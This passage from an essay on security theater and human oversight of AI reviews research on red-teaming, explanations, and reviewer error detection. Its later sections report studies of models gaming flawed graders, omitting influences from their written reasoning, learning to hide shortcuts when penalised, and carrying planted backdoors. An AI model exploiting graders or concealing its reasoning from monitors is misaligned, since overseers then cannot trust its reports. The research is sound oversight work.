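The Cato Institute's *Are We Safe Enough?* makes a more optimistic argument, using a risk model in which a terrorist group has about a 1 in 50 chance of successfully bombing an airliner and about a 1 in 150 chance of hijacking one. Those odds would probably deter most groups, and the modellers say their assumptions generally favour the terrorists. The estimate can be right even if checkpoints are poor, because other layers of security may stop an attack. But if a checkpoint stopped only 4 percent of bombers, the other layers would have to stop about 98 percent of the rest to bring the odds down to 1 in 50. The model would then support those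 other layers more than the checkpoint.

Roth was less willing to rely on them. He noted that 17 of the 19 September 11 hijackers were unknown to the intelligence services, and concluded that there was no easy substitute for screening every passenger. He also said it would be misleading to imply that his tests did not reflect the effectiveness of aviation security as a whole. The disagreement is partly about how independent the layers are, because if a bomb gets through the checkpoint when nobody suspects its owner, the intelligence services have probably missed the owner too.

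Deterrence also depends on what attackers believe, so publishing the news that 67 of 70 testers got through screening may encourage attacks. But keeping the result secret leaves the public with no way to judge the screening. An organisation that withholds results for this reason should at least let independent inspectors see them and act on them.

### When is theater worth having?

Schneier usually criticises security theater, but *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) defends some of it. While visiting friends with a new baby, he noticed that the hospital had put a radio-tagged ankle bracelet on every newborn, which would set off an alarm if anyone carried the baby out of the maternity ward. He calculated that about 233 babies had been abducted in the United States over 22 years, or roughly 1 in every 375,000 born, while about 1 in 145 American babies died in infancy. He concluded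 that the bracelets were mainly meant to reassure mothers, who had to watch doctors take their babies away for one test after another.

On this view, the bracelets are worthwhile because the mothers' fear was out of proportion to the risk, and a cheap measure that calmed them brought their feeling of security closer to their actual security. Schneier makes a similar argument for tamper-resistant packaging, which drug companies introduced after several well-publicised poisonings in the 1980s, although a poisoner with a syringe can get through the seal. He even defends the National Guard soldiers who stood in airports with unloaded guns after September 11. They weren't trained to improve the screening, but people were too frightened to fly even though flying was safe enough.

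The journalist Peter Glaskowsky heard Schneier make this case at a security conference. In *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, Glaskowsky (2008) agrees with much of it but calls theater "a kind of fraud". He also reports an objection from the audience that if the real danger later grows, people will still feel reassured by the measure and underestimate the threat. People pay little attention to such measures once they are used to them, and Schneier himself gave a small example. He opened a sealed bottle of water while telling the audience about tamper-evident packaging, and didn't notice the connection until Glaskowsky pointed it out.

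Measures meant to restore confidence can also put people off. The Cornell economists Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon estimated in 2007 that the baggage screening introduced at American airports in late 2002 had reduced passenger numbers by about 6 percent. Some people drove instead, and the economists attributed 129 extra road deaths in the last quarter of 2002 to this switch.

The defence works for the bracelets because someone was counting the abductions. If abductions became more common, hospitals could find out and respond, however relaxed the mothers were. Organisations that use AI often have no such count. An insurer that doesn't know its base rate can't tell whether its patients are too worried or not worried enough, so it has no reason to think reassurance would bring them closer to the truth. The risk can also change when a supplier updates the system or a new kind of claim arrives,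 while the insurer goes on telling patients that a doctor reviews every decision.

### Safety work and the safety of work

Rae and Provan distinguish the "safety of work", which means preventing injury, from "safety work", the activities carried out in its name. It is extremely difficult to show that injuries have been prevented, so organisations rely on evidence of safety work instead. This explains ineffective measures better than deception does, because most organisations that spend effort on them aren't trying to fool anyone.

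In a talk to Australian workplace inspectors, *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, Provan and Rae (2020) use examples to distinguish the two. The safety of work depends on the surroundings, the people nearby, the tools and the way someone does the job. A written risk assessment can improve these only if someone reads it, thinks differently because of it and then acts differently on site, and each of these steps can fail. Provan had come across a 26-page method statement for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product from a hardware shop. It is hard to believe that the document's length made anyone spray more safely.

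Rae and Provan divide safety work into four kinds, which the critical blog post *Smoke Screen Safety* lists:

- Social safety affirms that people value safety and are achieving it. An example is the "safety moment", a few minutes at the start of a meeting when someone talks about safety.
- Demonstrated safety proves to outsiders, such as inspectors or clients, that the organisation is safe.
- Administrative safety consists of setting up rules and requirements and following them.
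- Physical safety changes the working environment itself, for example by putting a guard on a machine.

The blog post accepts that many safety activities do nothing to make work safer, but criticizes the list of four kinds for leaving out ethics and the people who face the risk. That may be a fair criticism of a general theory of safety, but the list is still useful for sorting activities by what they are meant to achieve.

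An insurer's AI oversight can include all four. A town-hall meeting about responsible AI is social safety, a report to the regulator on the number of reviewed claims is demonstrated safety, and updating the review log is administrative safety. The closest equivalent of physical safety is a change to how decisions are made, such as giving the reviewer the patient's full file or blocking automatic refusals of cancer treatment. An insurer could do a lot of the other three and still make the same 20 mistakes a week.

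*An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) used the four kinds to study what safety staff do. The researchers interviewed 12 mid-level and senior safety professionals every month for six months, and one observed work in the field for more than 240 hours. The professionals concentrated on social, demonstrated and administrative work, and often couldn't say what a task was for. The researchers found no work directed at reducing the risks to workers, even though safety professionals' job is often described as preventing harm. The sample was small, however, and line managers or engineers may have been doing the physical work instead.

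Rae and Provan see reasons for organisations to keep some activities that fail to prevent injuries. A company that did no safety work could not convince regulators, customers and its own staff that it was doing enough, and might be unable to operate. Safety moments let people put safety first for a few minutes before they have to trade it off against other things in the rest of the meeting. The danger is treating these activities as proof that the work is safe. Provan adds that pressure to comply can make matters worse by leading people to hide how they really work. Field staff at one company told him they would only ever report "things that we can't hide".

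### Is red-teaming AI models theater?

Red-teaming means attacking your own system to find its weaknesses before someone else does, as in the airport tests. AI developers use the term for attempts to make a model produce harmful output. In January 2024, companies and governments were presenting red-teaming as a central part of AI safety. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) surveyed recent cases and the research literature, and found significant open questions about what the term meant and what role red-teaming could play in regulation. The paper argued that red-teaming could be valuable, but that treating it as a cure for every risk came close to security theater. It also included a bank of questions to guide future exercises.

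The charge that red teaming reassures people without changing anything is strongest when the red team finds nothing. As with any test that finds no problems, we then need to know how often the testers would have found a real flaw.

Some of the direct evidence produced since 2024 supports the charge. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks on language models. In the original tests of most of these defences, almost no attacks had succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they broke most of the 12 with success rates above 90 percent. The original tests therefore gave almost no evidence of security against a determined attacker, since weak defences passed them easily.

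A search for flaws can be a real test. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what was wrong. Three teams found the objective. The fourth, which could only query the model without access to its internals or training data, did not. Four teams and one planted flaw are far too few to estimate reliably how often investigators find flaws. But unlike a statement that experts spent thousands of hours on a model, the experiment tested whether the investigators could find a flaw that was known to be there.

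Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has also required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, or red-teaming. The requirement makes the tests harder to skip, but it also turns them into what Rae and Provan call demonstrated safety and gives developers a reason to produce a tidy document.

### The illusion of control

In the examples so far, people took reassurance from what others did for them. People may also overestimate their own influence. The psychologist Ellen Langer named this the "illusion of control" in a 1975 paper of that title. In its best-known experiment, office workers bought lottery tickets for a dollar each. Some chose their ticket and others were given one. Before the draw, the experimenter asked what price they would sell their ticket for. Those who had chosen asked for $8.67 on average and the others $1.96, although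 every ticket had the same chance of winning.

A selling price is an indirect measure of whether choosing a ticket made people feel luckier. The tickets carried pictures of football players, and someone who had picked a favourite player might want more money for the ticket without thinking it more likely to win.

Later experiments have cast serious doubt on the usual interpretation of Langer's results. In *Click'n'Roll*, Filippin and Crosetto (2016) gave people control over which lottery they played or over how chance settled it, with real money at stake. They found no illusion of control in participants' bets or in their beliefs about winning. In *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. Choice rarely made people feel more likely to get a good outcome unless it did make one more likely. In the exceptions,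 some participants already believed that the options differed, and choice merely let them act on that belief. Langer's prices are therefore weak evidence that any pointless choice makes people feel in control.

Studies that use only lotteries also can't show whether people generally overestimate their control, because someone who has no control can only err by overestimating it. In *Keeping the Illusion of Control under Control*, Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011) varied how much control participants had. Participants overestimated their control when they had little, but tended to underestimate it when they had a lot. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after finding misconduct, which she denies, in other papers, but older evidence points the same way. Alloy and Abramson (1979) had students judge how much pressing a button controlled a green light. Students who were not depressed overestimated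 their control in some conditions where they had none, but underestimated real control when they didn't want the outcome.

If people's estimates drift towards the middle like this, asking reviewers whether they feel in control is a poor way to assess oversight. A claims reviewer with almost no influence and one who prevents most of the system's mistakes may both report a moderate amount of influence.

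### Settings that do nothing and small adjustments

Software gives people many controls whose effects they can't easily check. In *The Illusion of Control: Placebo Effects of Control Settings* (2018), Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues studied controls that were supposed to change which posts appeared in a social media feed. Some worked and others acted at random. People were more satisfied with their feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked.

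This fits Schneier's account better than it fits a general illusion of control. A user who moves a slider towards "more posts from close friends" doesn't know how the feed would have looked otherwise, so they have no clear examples to learn from. The researchers also found that users often blamed themselves when the feed didn't match their expectations, even if the control was random. Someone who thinks they used a setting badly has little reason to report that it is broken. The same could happen to a reviewer whose corrections have no effect, although most people care much less about a social media feed than about their work.

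Even a small amount of real control can make people much more willing to rely on an algorithm. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked participants to predict students' scores on a maths test and paid them more for accurate predictions. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model. They were told that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. About a third chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three quarters when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

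A second study varied how far participants could adjust the model's forecasts. Roughly 70 percent chose the model whether the limit was 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, compared with just under half of those who couldn't change the forecasts at all. An adjustment of 2 percentiles can barely reduce a typical error of 17.5, so participants seem to have wanted some control without caring much about the amount.

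The reassurance was useful in this case because the model was more accurate than the participants, and those who could modify it performed better because they were more likely to use it. A hospital with an excellent diagnostic system might reasonably let doctors make small adjustments for the same reason. But the effect doesn't depend on the model being good. A company could let people make small adjustments to a bad system so that they accept it, and then cite this as proof of human control.

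### The effect of saying that a human is involved

Patients and members of the public usually have no control over the system and know only that a human is supposed to be involved. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* reviews research on how they react. It describes two imaginary hospitals that use the same AI tool to plan treatments, one that fully automates the plans and one where doctors review them. According to the review, a growing number of studies find that people feel more comfortable with AI when a human takes part, but the evidence that human oversight reduces risk is limited.

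The review gives several reasons for this preference. People may expect a doctor to catch mistakes, take account of their circumstances or show empathy. They may think they could ask a doctor for an explanation or persuade one to change the plan, and that someone will be responsible if things go wrong. A human's presence alone can also make a new process feel familiar, as the picture of a bank card does when someone pays with a phone.

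Most of these expectations are reasonable if the doctor meets the conditions for effective oversight. But a doctor who can't understand the system's output can't give the patient a real explanation, and the patient gains nothing by persuading a doctor who has no authority to change the plan. The patient normally can't tell whether the doctor meets these conditions. An explanation from the system itself may also raise trust, even if it is empty.

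The size of the effect is less clear. Many of these studies rely on imagined situations, and what people say about an imaginary hospital may not predict what they do when they are ill. Human involvement also does not always remove distrust of AI. In *Influence of Believed AI Involvement on the Perception of Digital Medical Advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 people medical advice and varied only its supposed source. Participants rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, when it was labeled as coming from a doctor working with AI rather than a doctor alone. Mentioning human oversight may therefore make AI more acceptable than full automation but still less acceptable than a human.

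Attitudes may change as people get used to AI, but for now an organisation that adds a reviewer can expect some gain in trust whether that reviewer catches 80 percent of the mistakes or 2 percent. An effective reviewer needs time, training and access to the files, all of which cost money. If the public can't tell an effective reviewer from an ineffective one, an organisation that cares only about its reputation has little reason to pay for the better one.

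## Does seeing how an AI system works give control over it?

If outsiders can't tell an effective reviewer from an ineffective one, an obvious remedy is to let them look inside the system. An insurer could publish its model, attach an explanation to every recommendation, or show the reviewer the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. But these disclosures help a patient only if somebody can use them to stop a wrong refusal.

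In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) argue that people too easily equate seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it. They list ten limits of transparency, which fall roughly into three groups: information isn't disclosed, people don't understand it, or they lack the power to act on it.

Disclosure can fail when an organisation releases so much material that nobody can find the important part. It can also do harm, for instance by exposing private data. There are options between complete secrecy and complete disclosure, though people debating openness tend to overlook them. An insurer could show patients' files to an inspector without publishing them. Systems also change, so the version a company discloses in March may not be the one that refused a claim in January.

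People given information about an AI system still have to understand it. Someone can look at every part of a system without learning how it behaves in use, and some systems are so large that their own engineers can't explain a particular output. Professionals also influence what counts as an adequate explanation, and they may prefer one that only their colleagues can follow.

Finally, a patient may understand exactly why the insurer refused a claim and still have no way to reverse the decision. Ananny and Crawford also object that transparency often leaves the checking to individuals, though not every patient has the time and skill to audit an insurer. Their remaining limit, that transparency doesn't necessarily build trust, is less clearly a problem here, since people may be right to lose trust because of what they see.

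Comprehension and the power to act correspond to two of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for an effective overseer: access to the relevant facts and causal power. Disclosure can help with the first but not the second. This argument is about what can go wrong, and we need experiments to learn how often it does.

### How attribution methods work

A feature-attribution explanation gives each input to a model a number for how much it mattered to the output. Suppose an insurer's model gives each claim a score S, and a higher score makes refusal more likely:

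S = 0.3 × (cost in thousands of dollars) + 0.1 × (earlier claims this year)

For an $8,000 claim from a patient with four earlier claims, S is 2.4 + 0.4 = 2.8. One kind of explanation gives the gradient, which is how fast the score changes as each input changes. Here the gradient is 0.3 for cost and 0.1 for earlier claims. Another kind multiplies the gradient by the input, which gives 2.4 and 0.4, so the reviewer can see that most of the score comes from the cost.

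A neural network that classifies images has millions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the effect of one pixel depends on the other pixels. Software can still calculate each pixel's gradient for a particular image by working backwards through the network's layers. Colouring the pixels by their gradients produces a saliency map, which is brightest where a small change would affect the score most.

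There are many variants. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values on the way back through the network, which produces cleaner pictures. Integrated gradients starts from a baseline b, such as a black image, and averages the gradient while the image x gradually appears:

IG(x) = (x − b) × ∫₀¹ S′(b + α(x − b)) dα

Here S′ is the gradient and α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the full image). The values add up to the image's score minus the baseline's score. For the insurer's formula, with a baseline of zero, the values are again 2.4 and 0.4.

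### Saliency maps that barely depend on the model

People often judge a saliency map by whether it highlights something sensible, such as the bird in a photograph of a bird. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this standard in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They took a network trained to recognise objects in photographs and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 steps, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back towards the input. By the end the network could no longer recognise anything, so any explanation of how it recognised birds should have changed completely.

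The maps from plain gradients and from a method called GradCAM did change. But the maps from Guided Backpropagation, and from Guided GradCAM, which combines it with GradCAM, stayed almost the same however much of the network the researchers destroyed. With integrated gradients, the pattern of positive and negative values was soon scrambled, but the outline of the bird remained visible, so a person judging by eye could have mistaken the map for a real explanation.

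In another test, the researchers shuffled the labels in the training data and trained networks to memorise them. These networks could only guess on new images, but Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as relevant.

The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a model. An inspector who approved a network because its map outlined the bird would also have approved a network with random weights. The likelihood ratio of such an approval is close to 1, so it provides almost no evidence that the network has learned anything.

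*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later showed that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the images used. Its researchers built images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test, as plain gradients did, so the method can be informative in some settings. But the paper also points out that nobody knows what the correct map would look like, so people inspecting the maps still find it hard to criticise a plausible one.

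Some developers now run the randomisation test on their own methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, reports that the maps from a new image classifier changed greatly when its weights were randomised. Passing the test shows that a map depends on the model, which is a minimum requirement. Only experiments with people can establish whether someone can use the map to catch a mistake.

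### Do visible models help people spot large errors?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people notice a model's mistakes more easily when they can see its formula. In four experiments, about 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices in New York with the help of a model. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its prediction. The model used either two facts about the apartment or eight, but the researchers chose apartments for which both versions almost always made the same prediction. Any difference in behaviour would therefore come from how they presented the model.

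Participants who saw the two-input formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, so in that sense they understood it. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-input black box, even though the model was more accurate than they were.

To test error detection, the researchers included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom and ignored how few bedrooms there were, so its prediction was far too high. In the first two experiments, participants who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than those who could not, even though the cause of the error was visible in the formula.

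The researchers suspected that people overlooked the strange layout because the formula had overloaded them with information. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. In the third, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who could see the formula corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. This is weaker evidence because it compares separate experiments. Still, an insurer might help its reviewers more by flagging unusual claims and asking for their opinion before they see the model's than by displaying the model's weights.

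The participants were online workers paid a small flat fee, and the test of error detection used only two unusual apartments. An experienced estate agent might have used the formula better. But the experiments refute the idea that seeing how a model works automatically makes people better at catching its errors.

### Explanations without content

An explanation may also change people's behaviour without telling them anything. In the 1970s Ellen Langer, who studied the illusion of control, had researchers ask people at a photocopier to let them go first. When the request was small, 60 percent agreed when given no reason, and 94 percent agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. When the reason was only "because I have to make copies", 93 percent agreed.

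Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, ran a similar study with a mock-up nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother. A third got no explanations, and a third got real ones, including how certain the system was. The rest got placebo explanations, such as that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

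On most questions about trust, people given placebo explanations gave ratings similar to those of people given real explanations, and higher than those of people given none. They also felt they understood the algorithm about as well as people given real explanations did. When the app recommended a salad for lunch, four out of ten people in each group with explanations chose it, and nobody in the group without explanations did.

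With only ten people per group, a gap as large as 0 against 4 would arise by chance about 9 percent of the time, so this evidence is suggestive at best. In Langer's own experiment, the empty reason also stopped working when the request was bigger, so people may pay more attention to an explanation of a cancer diagnosis than to one about lunch.

Not every study has found the effect. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether a song had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. People given bogus explanations were less likely to follow the AI, and participants tended to favour their own intuition. A bad explanation can evidently put people off if they have an opinion of their own. Either way, researchers should follow Eiband and colleagues' advice to compare a new explanation with a placebo as well as with no explanation, since otherwise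 they can't tell whether its content made the difference.

### Radiologists and language models

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists each diagnose 20 real cases from short descriptions and scans. One group worked alone. The others received advice from the language model GPT-4, either as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a list of the five most likely diagnoses with brief justifications, or as step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis.

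The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those given only a diagnosis. The 7.2-point estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.3 to 14.2. Radiologists given the list of five were not clearly more accurate than those without AI.

Spitzer and colleagues' data only partly support their conclusion that the reasoning helped doctors recognise and correct the model's errors. When the model was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4 percent of the time. For those who saw a bare diagnosis, the figure was 25.0 or 30.6 percent, depending on whether the short accompanying text was correct. The reasoning therefore looks no better than a bare diagnosis at helping doctors reject bad advice, though it looks much better than the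 list of five options, where the figures were 63.3 and 80.0 percent. The researchers attribute the list's poor results to automation bias and to the false impression that five options cover every possibility.

The quality of the explanation also mattered little. Radiologists followed a correct diagnosis 94.0 percent of the time when the step-by-step reasoning contained mistakes, and 90.8 percent of the time when the reasoning was correct. If they had been using the reasoning to check the diagnosis, they should have followed it less often when the reasoning was flawed.

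Some of the benefit may have come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75 percent when it did not. When the researchers adjusted for this difference statistically, step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage. But when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, they found no significant effect, though this also removed many of the cases in which advice could have made a difference. The model alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so no format achieved what Gaube and colleagues call synergy. Radiologists rated the advice about equally helpful in every format, so asking them would not have revealed which one worked best.

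### What a language model's written reasoning leaves out

The question for the radiologists was whether the reasoning was medically sound, but an overseer of an AI system often needs to know whether the reasoning reveals why the model gave its answer. Many current language models write a long chain of thought before answering, which is not necessarily an accurate record of how they reached their conclusion. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as the extent to which the written steps match the mechanisms the model actually used.

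The reasoning steps a language model writes out are not guaranteed to show how it reached its answer. The model produces text one small piece at a time, and for each piece it passes the prompt and everything it has written so far through many layers of calculation. The written steps can therefore influence the answer, but so can anything else in the prompt, whether or not the model mentions it. Training usually rewards correct answers, which a model can produce without accurately describing how it got them. Even when a computer verifies every step of a proof, the check shows only that the conclusion follows, not how the model found it.

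Because a model's internal calculations are hard to interpret, researchers mostly look for inconsistencies in its behaviour. They may ask two contradictory questions and see whether the model justifies the same answer to both. They may also cut its written reasoning short or insert a mistake into it. If the model's final answer doesn't change, the reasoning probably didn't produce it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a clue to the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured option A. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the clue was there, the clue had presumably influenced it, and a faithful explanation would mention the clue. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in only 25 percent of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. The unfaithful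 explanations tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so the models weren't leaving out the clue to save space.

The same researchers trained models in six settings where a flaw in the grading let them earn rewards for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99 percent of the time, but in five of the settings they mentioned it in their written reasoning in fewer than 2 percent of cases. An overseer who relied on that reasoning would have missed nearly all of the exploitation in those five settings.

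Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, replied in 2025 that written reasoning can be highly informative even if it is sometimes unfaithful. A model can use a simple clue without writing anything down. When METR made the clues so complicated that the models had to work through them in writing, the reasoning almost always showed that they had used them. If that holds more widely, written reasoning is least reliable for detecting simple influences, such as a bias towards a name or a professor's opinion, and more reliable for detecting elaborate plans. It would therefore be more useful for detecting sabotage than discrimination against patients.

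Faithfulness also varies widely between models and tasks. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews research that found models trained to reason at length to be substantially more faithful than others, though the comparison used only one kind of hint. The paper also distinguishes faithfulness from "monitorability". A model's account may be accurate in what it says and still omit the factor an overseer most needs to know.

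### A penalty that made shortcuts harder to see

Written reasoning can also become less informative because of how a developer uses it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to earn a high grade without doing the task, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results.

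Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the run, which was small and wasn't part of any production model. During training, language about shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, so someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 percent more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

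If the signs in the solutions track the actual number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end of training for every 100 at the beginning. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. The 61 percent drop in language about shortcuts therefore exaggerated even the fall in mentioned shortcuts, perhaps because the discussions of them became shorter.

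The reasoning also became weaker evidence of good behaviour. If honest solutions never mention shortcuts, an honest solution was at first about 8.9 times as likely as a shortcut to produce a transcript that didn't mention one (1 / 0.112). By the end, it was only about 2.7 times as likely.

In a comparable run, after Google stopped showing the reasoning to the grading process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the decline, although we can't infer from one small run and one comparison how large the effect would be elsewhere. The result fits an earlier experiment at OpenAI, in which Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a model for writing about its intention to cheat, and it eventually learned to cheat without revealing the intention. Google now cites its own result as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

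An overseer who penalizes a model for shortcuts found in its written reasoning wants it to stop taking them, but the penalty rewards any change that makes them harder to find there. Staff who face punishment for reporting problems tend to hide them too. To keep written reasoning useful as a warning, a developer has to tolerate unwelcome content in it.

Other developments could also weaken oversight that relies on reading a model's chain of thought. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on a benchmark of how well models can control what they write in their chain of thought. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because the benchmark didn't exist yet. This ability makes the absence of suspicious text less reassuring, though it doesn't show that a model is hiding anything. *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms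 AI Safety Experts* (Slashdot, 2026), quoting TechCrunch, describes reports that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets it do some of its reasoning outside the usual sequence of steps. If a model does more of its reasoning without writing it down, overseers have less to read.

### Where transparency has helped

Looking inside a system sometimes reveals a fault that tests of accuracy would miss. Caruana and colleagues (2015) describe a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. Because the model was readable, doctors could see that it treated asthma as lowering the risk. Pneumonia patients with asthma had died less often in the data because hospitals had given them intensive care straight away. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put these patients in danger.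 Testing the model on more of the same data would have confirmed the pattern, so finding the problem took someone who knew medicine and could read the model.

Written reasoning can also improve detection, as long as nobody trains the model to hide things in it. In the OpenAI experiments, before any penalty on the reasoning, a second AI model checked for cheating on programming tasks. It caught about 95 percent of the cheating when it could read the first model's reasoning, and about 60 percent when it saw only the model's actions. This difference explains why safety researchers are so anxious to keep the reasoning readable.

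Measurements of a model's internal activity don't depend on what it writes. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) studied models that researchers had trained to misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. When a simple statistical test on the models' internal activity compared a random prompt that would set off the bad behaviour with one that wouldn't, it gave the dangerous prompt the higher score more than 99 percent of the time. But a fault that arises naturally may be much harder to detect than one that researchers planted. The auditing experiment by Marks and colleagues has the same limitation, and its results don't show whether access to the model's internals or to its training data mattered more.

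In these successes, unlike in the apartment experiments, the people or programs involved were looking for a fault and had a way to recognise it. *Transparent to whom*, a paper on algorithmic accountability, makes a similar point about the public, arguing that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience, meaning people who are able and willing to scrutinise what an organisation discloses.

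Journalists can be such an audience. In 2023, Lighthouse Reports and Wired published an investigation of a model that Rotterdam had used to decide which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The city had given the journalists access to the model itself, so they could change one characteristic of an imaginary person at a time and see how the score changed. Being a woman, having children and speaking poor Dutch all raised the score. A summary from the city would hardly have let anyone find this out independently. But Rotterdam had stopped using the model in 2021, so the disclosure came too late for the people the model had scored.

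Outsiders can sometimes have a large influence on a system without seeing inside it, if they can test it and publish the results. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three companies' commercial gender-classification software on photographs of politicians. The error rates reached 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women but were no higher than 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. Raji and Buolamwini tested the software again for a 2019 follow-up. All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered, had error rates of about 31 and 23 percent for the same group. The companies may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that publicity caused the improvement. But the three companies that improved were the ones whose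 customers could read how badly their products had done, and those companies had the power to fix the products.

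## How often do human reviewers catch an AI system's mistakes?

A claims reviewer has a few minutes per file, whereas journalists and auditors can spend months on one system. The reviewer sees recommendations one at a time and doesn't know which ones are wrong. In experiments, people in a similar position corrected between about a fifth and nearly 60 percent of wrong outputs. The share depends partly on how well people can tell a wrong output from a correct one, and partly on how readily they object.

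### Skill and readiness to object

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose applying signal detection theory to overseers. The theory separately measures the ability to detect errors, which they call sensitivity, and the tendency to report an error given some evidence of one, which they call response bias.

Imagine that every recommendation gives the claims reviewer an impression of how suspicious it looks. Wrong recommendations look more suspicious on average, but some correct ones look odd and some wrong ones look routine. The reviewer objects when the impression passes a threshold. In the standard model, the impressions from correct and wrong recommendations follow two bell curves of equal width, and sensitivity is the distance between their averages in standard deviations:

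d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(5%) is −1.64. A reviewer who tosses a coin has a d′ of 0. The threshold is

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A c of 0 lies halfway between the two averages, and a higher c means the reviewer wants more evidence before objecting. The table applies these formulas to the nominal and effective reviewers from the insurer example, then shifts each reviewer's threshold while keeping their sensitivity the same.

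| Reviewer | d′ | c | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Overrides per week | Mistakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.52 | 2.31 | 2% | 0.5% | 5 | 0.4 |
| Nominal, told to object more | 0.52 | 1.27 | 16% | 6.3% | 65 | 3 |
| Effective | 2.49 | 0.40 | 80% | 5% | 65 | 16 |
| Effective, reluctant to object | 2.49 | 1.57 | 37% | 0.25% | 10 | 7.5 |

Suppose a manager sees that the effective reviewer makes 65 overrides a week and sets the nominal reviewer the same target. The nominal reviewer can meet it without reading the files any better, by overriding everything that looks slightly odd. He then catches 3 of the 20 mistakes and overrides 62 correct recommendations. The reluctant version of the effective reviewer catches more than twice as many mistakes with less than a sixth of the overrides. The number of overrides is therefore a very poor measure of detection unless the manager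 also knows how many were right.

A manager can change a reviewer's threshold for flagging cases with a memo or a bonus, but raising sensitivity is harder because the reviewer has to see something that distinguishes the bad cases. Gaube and colleagues list possible obstacles, including a badly designed interface, too little time per case, and gaps in training or attention.

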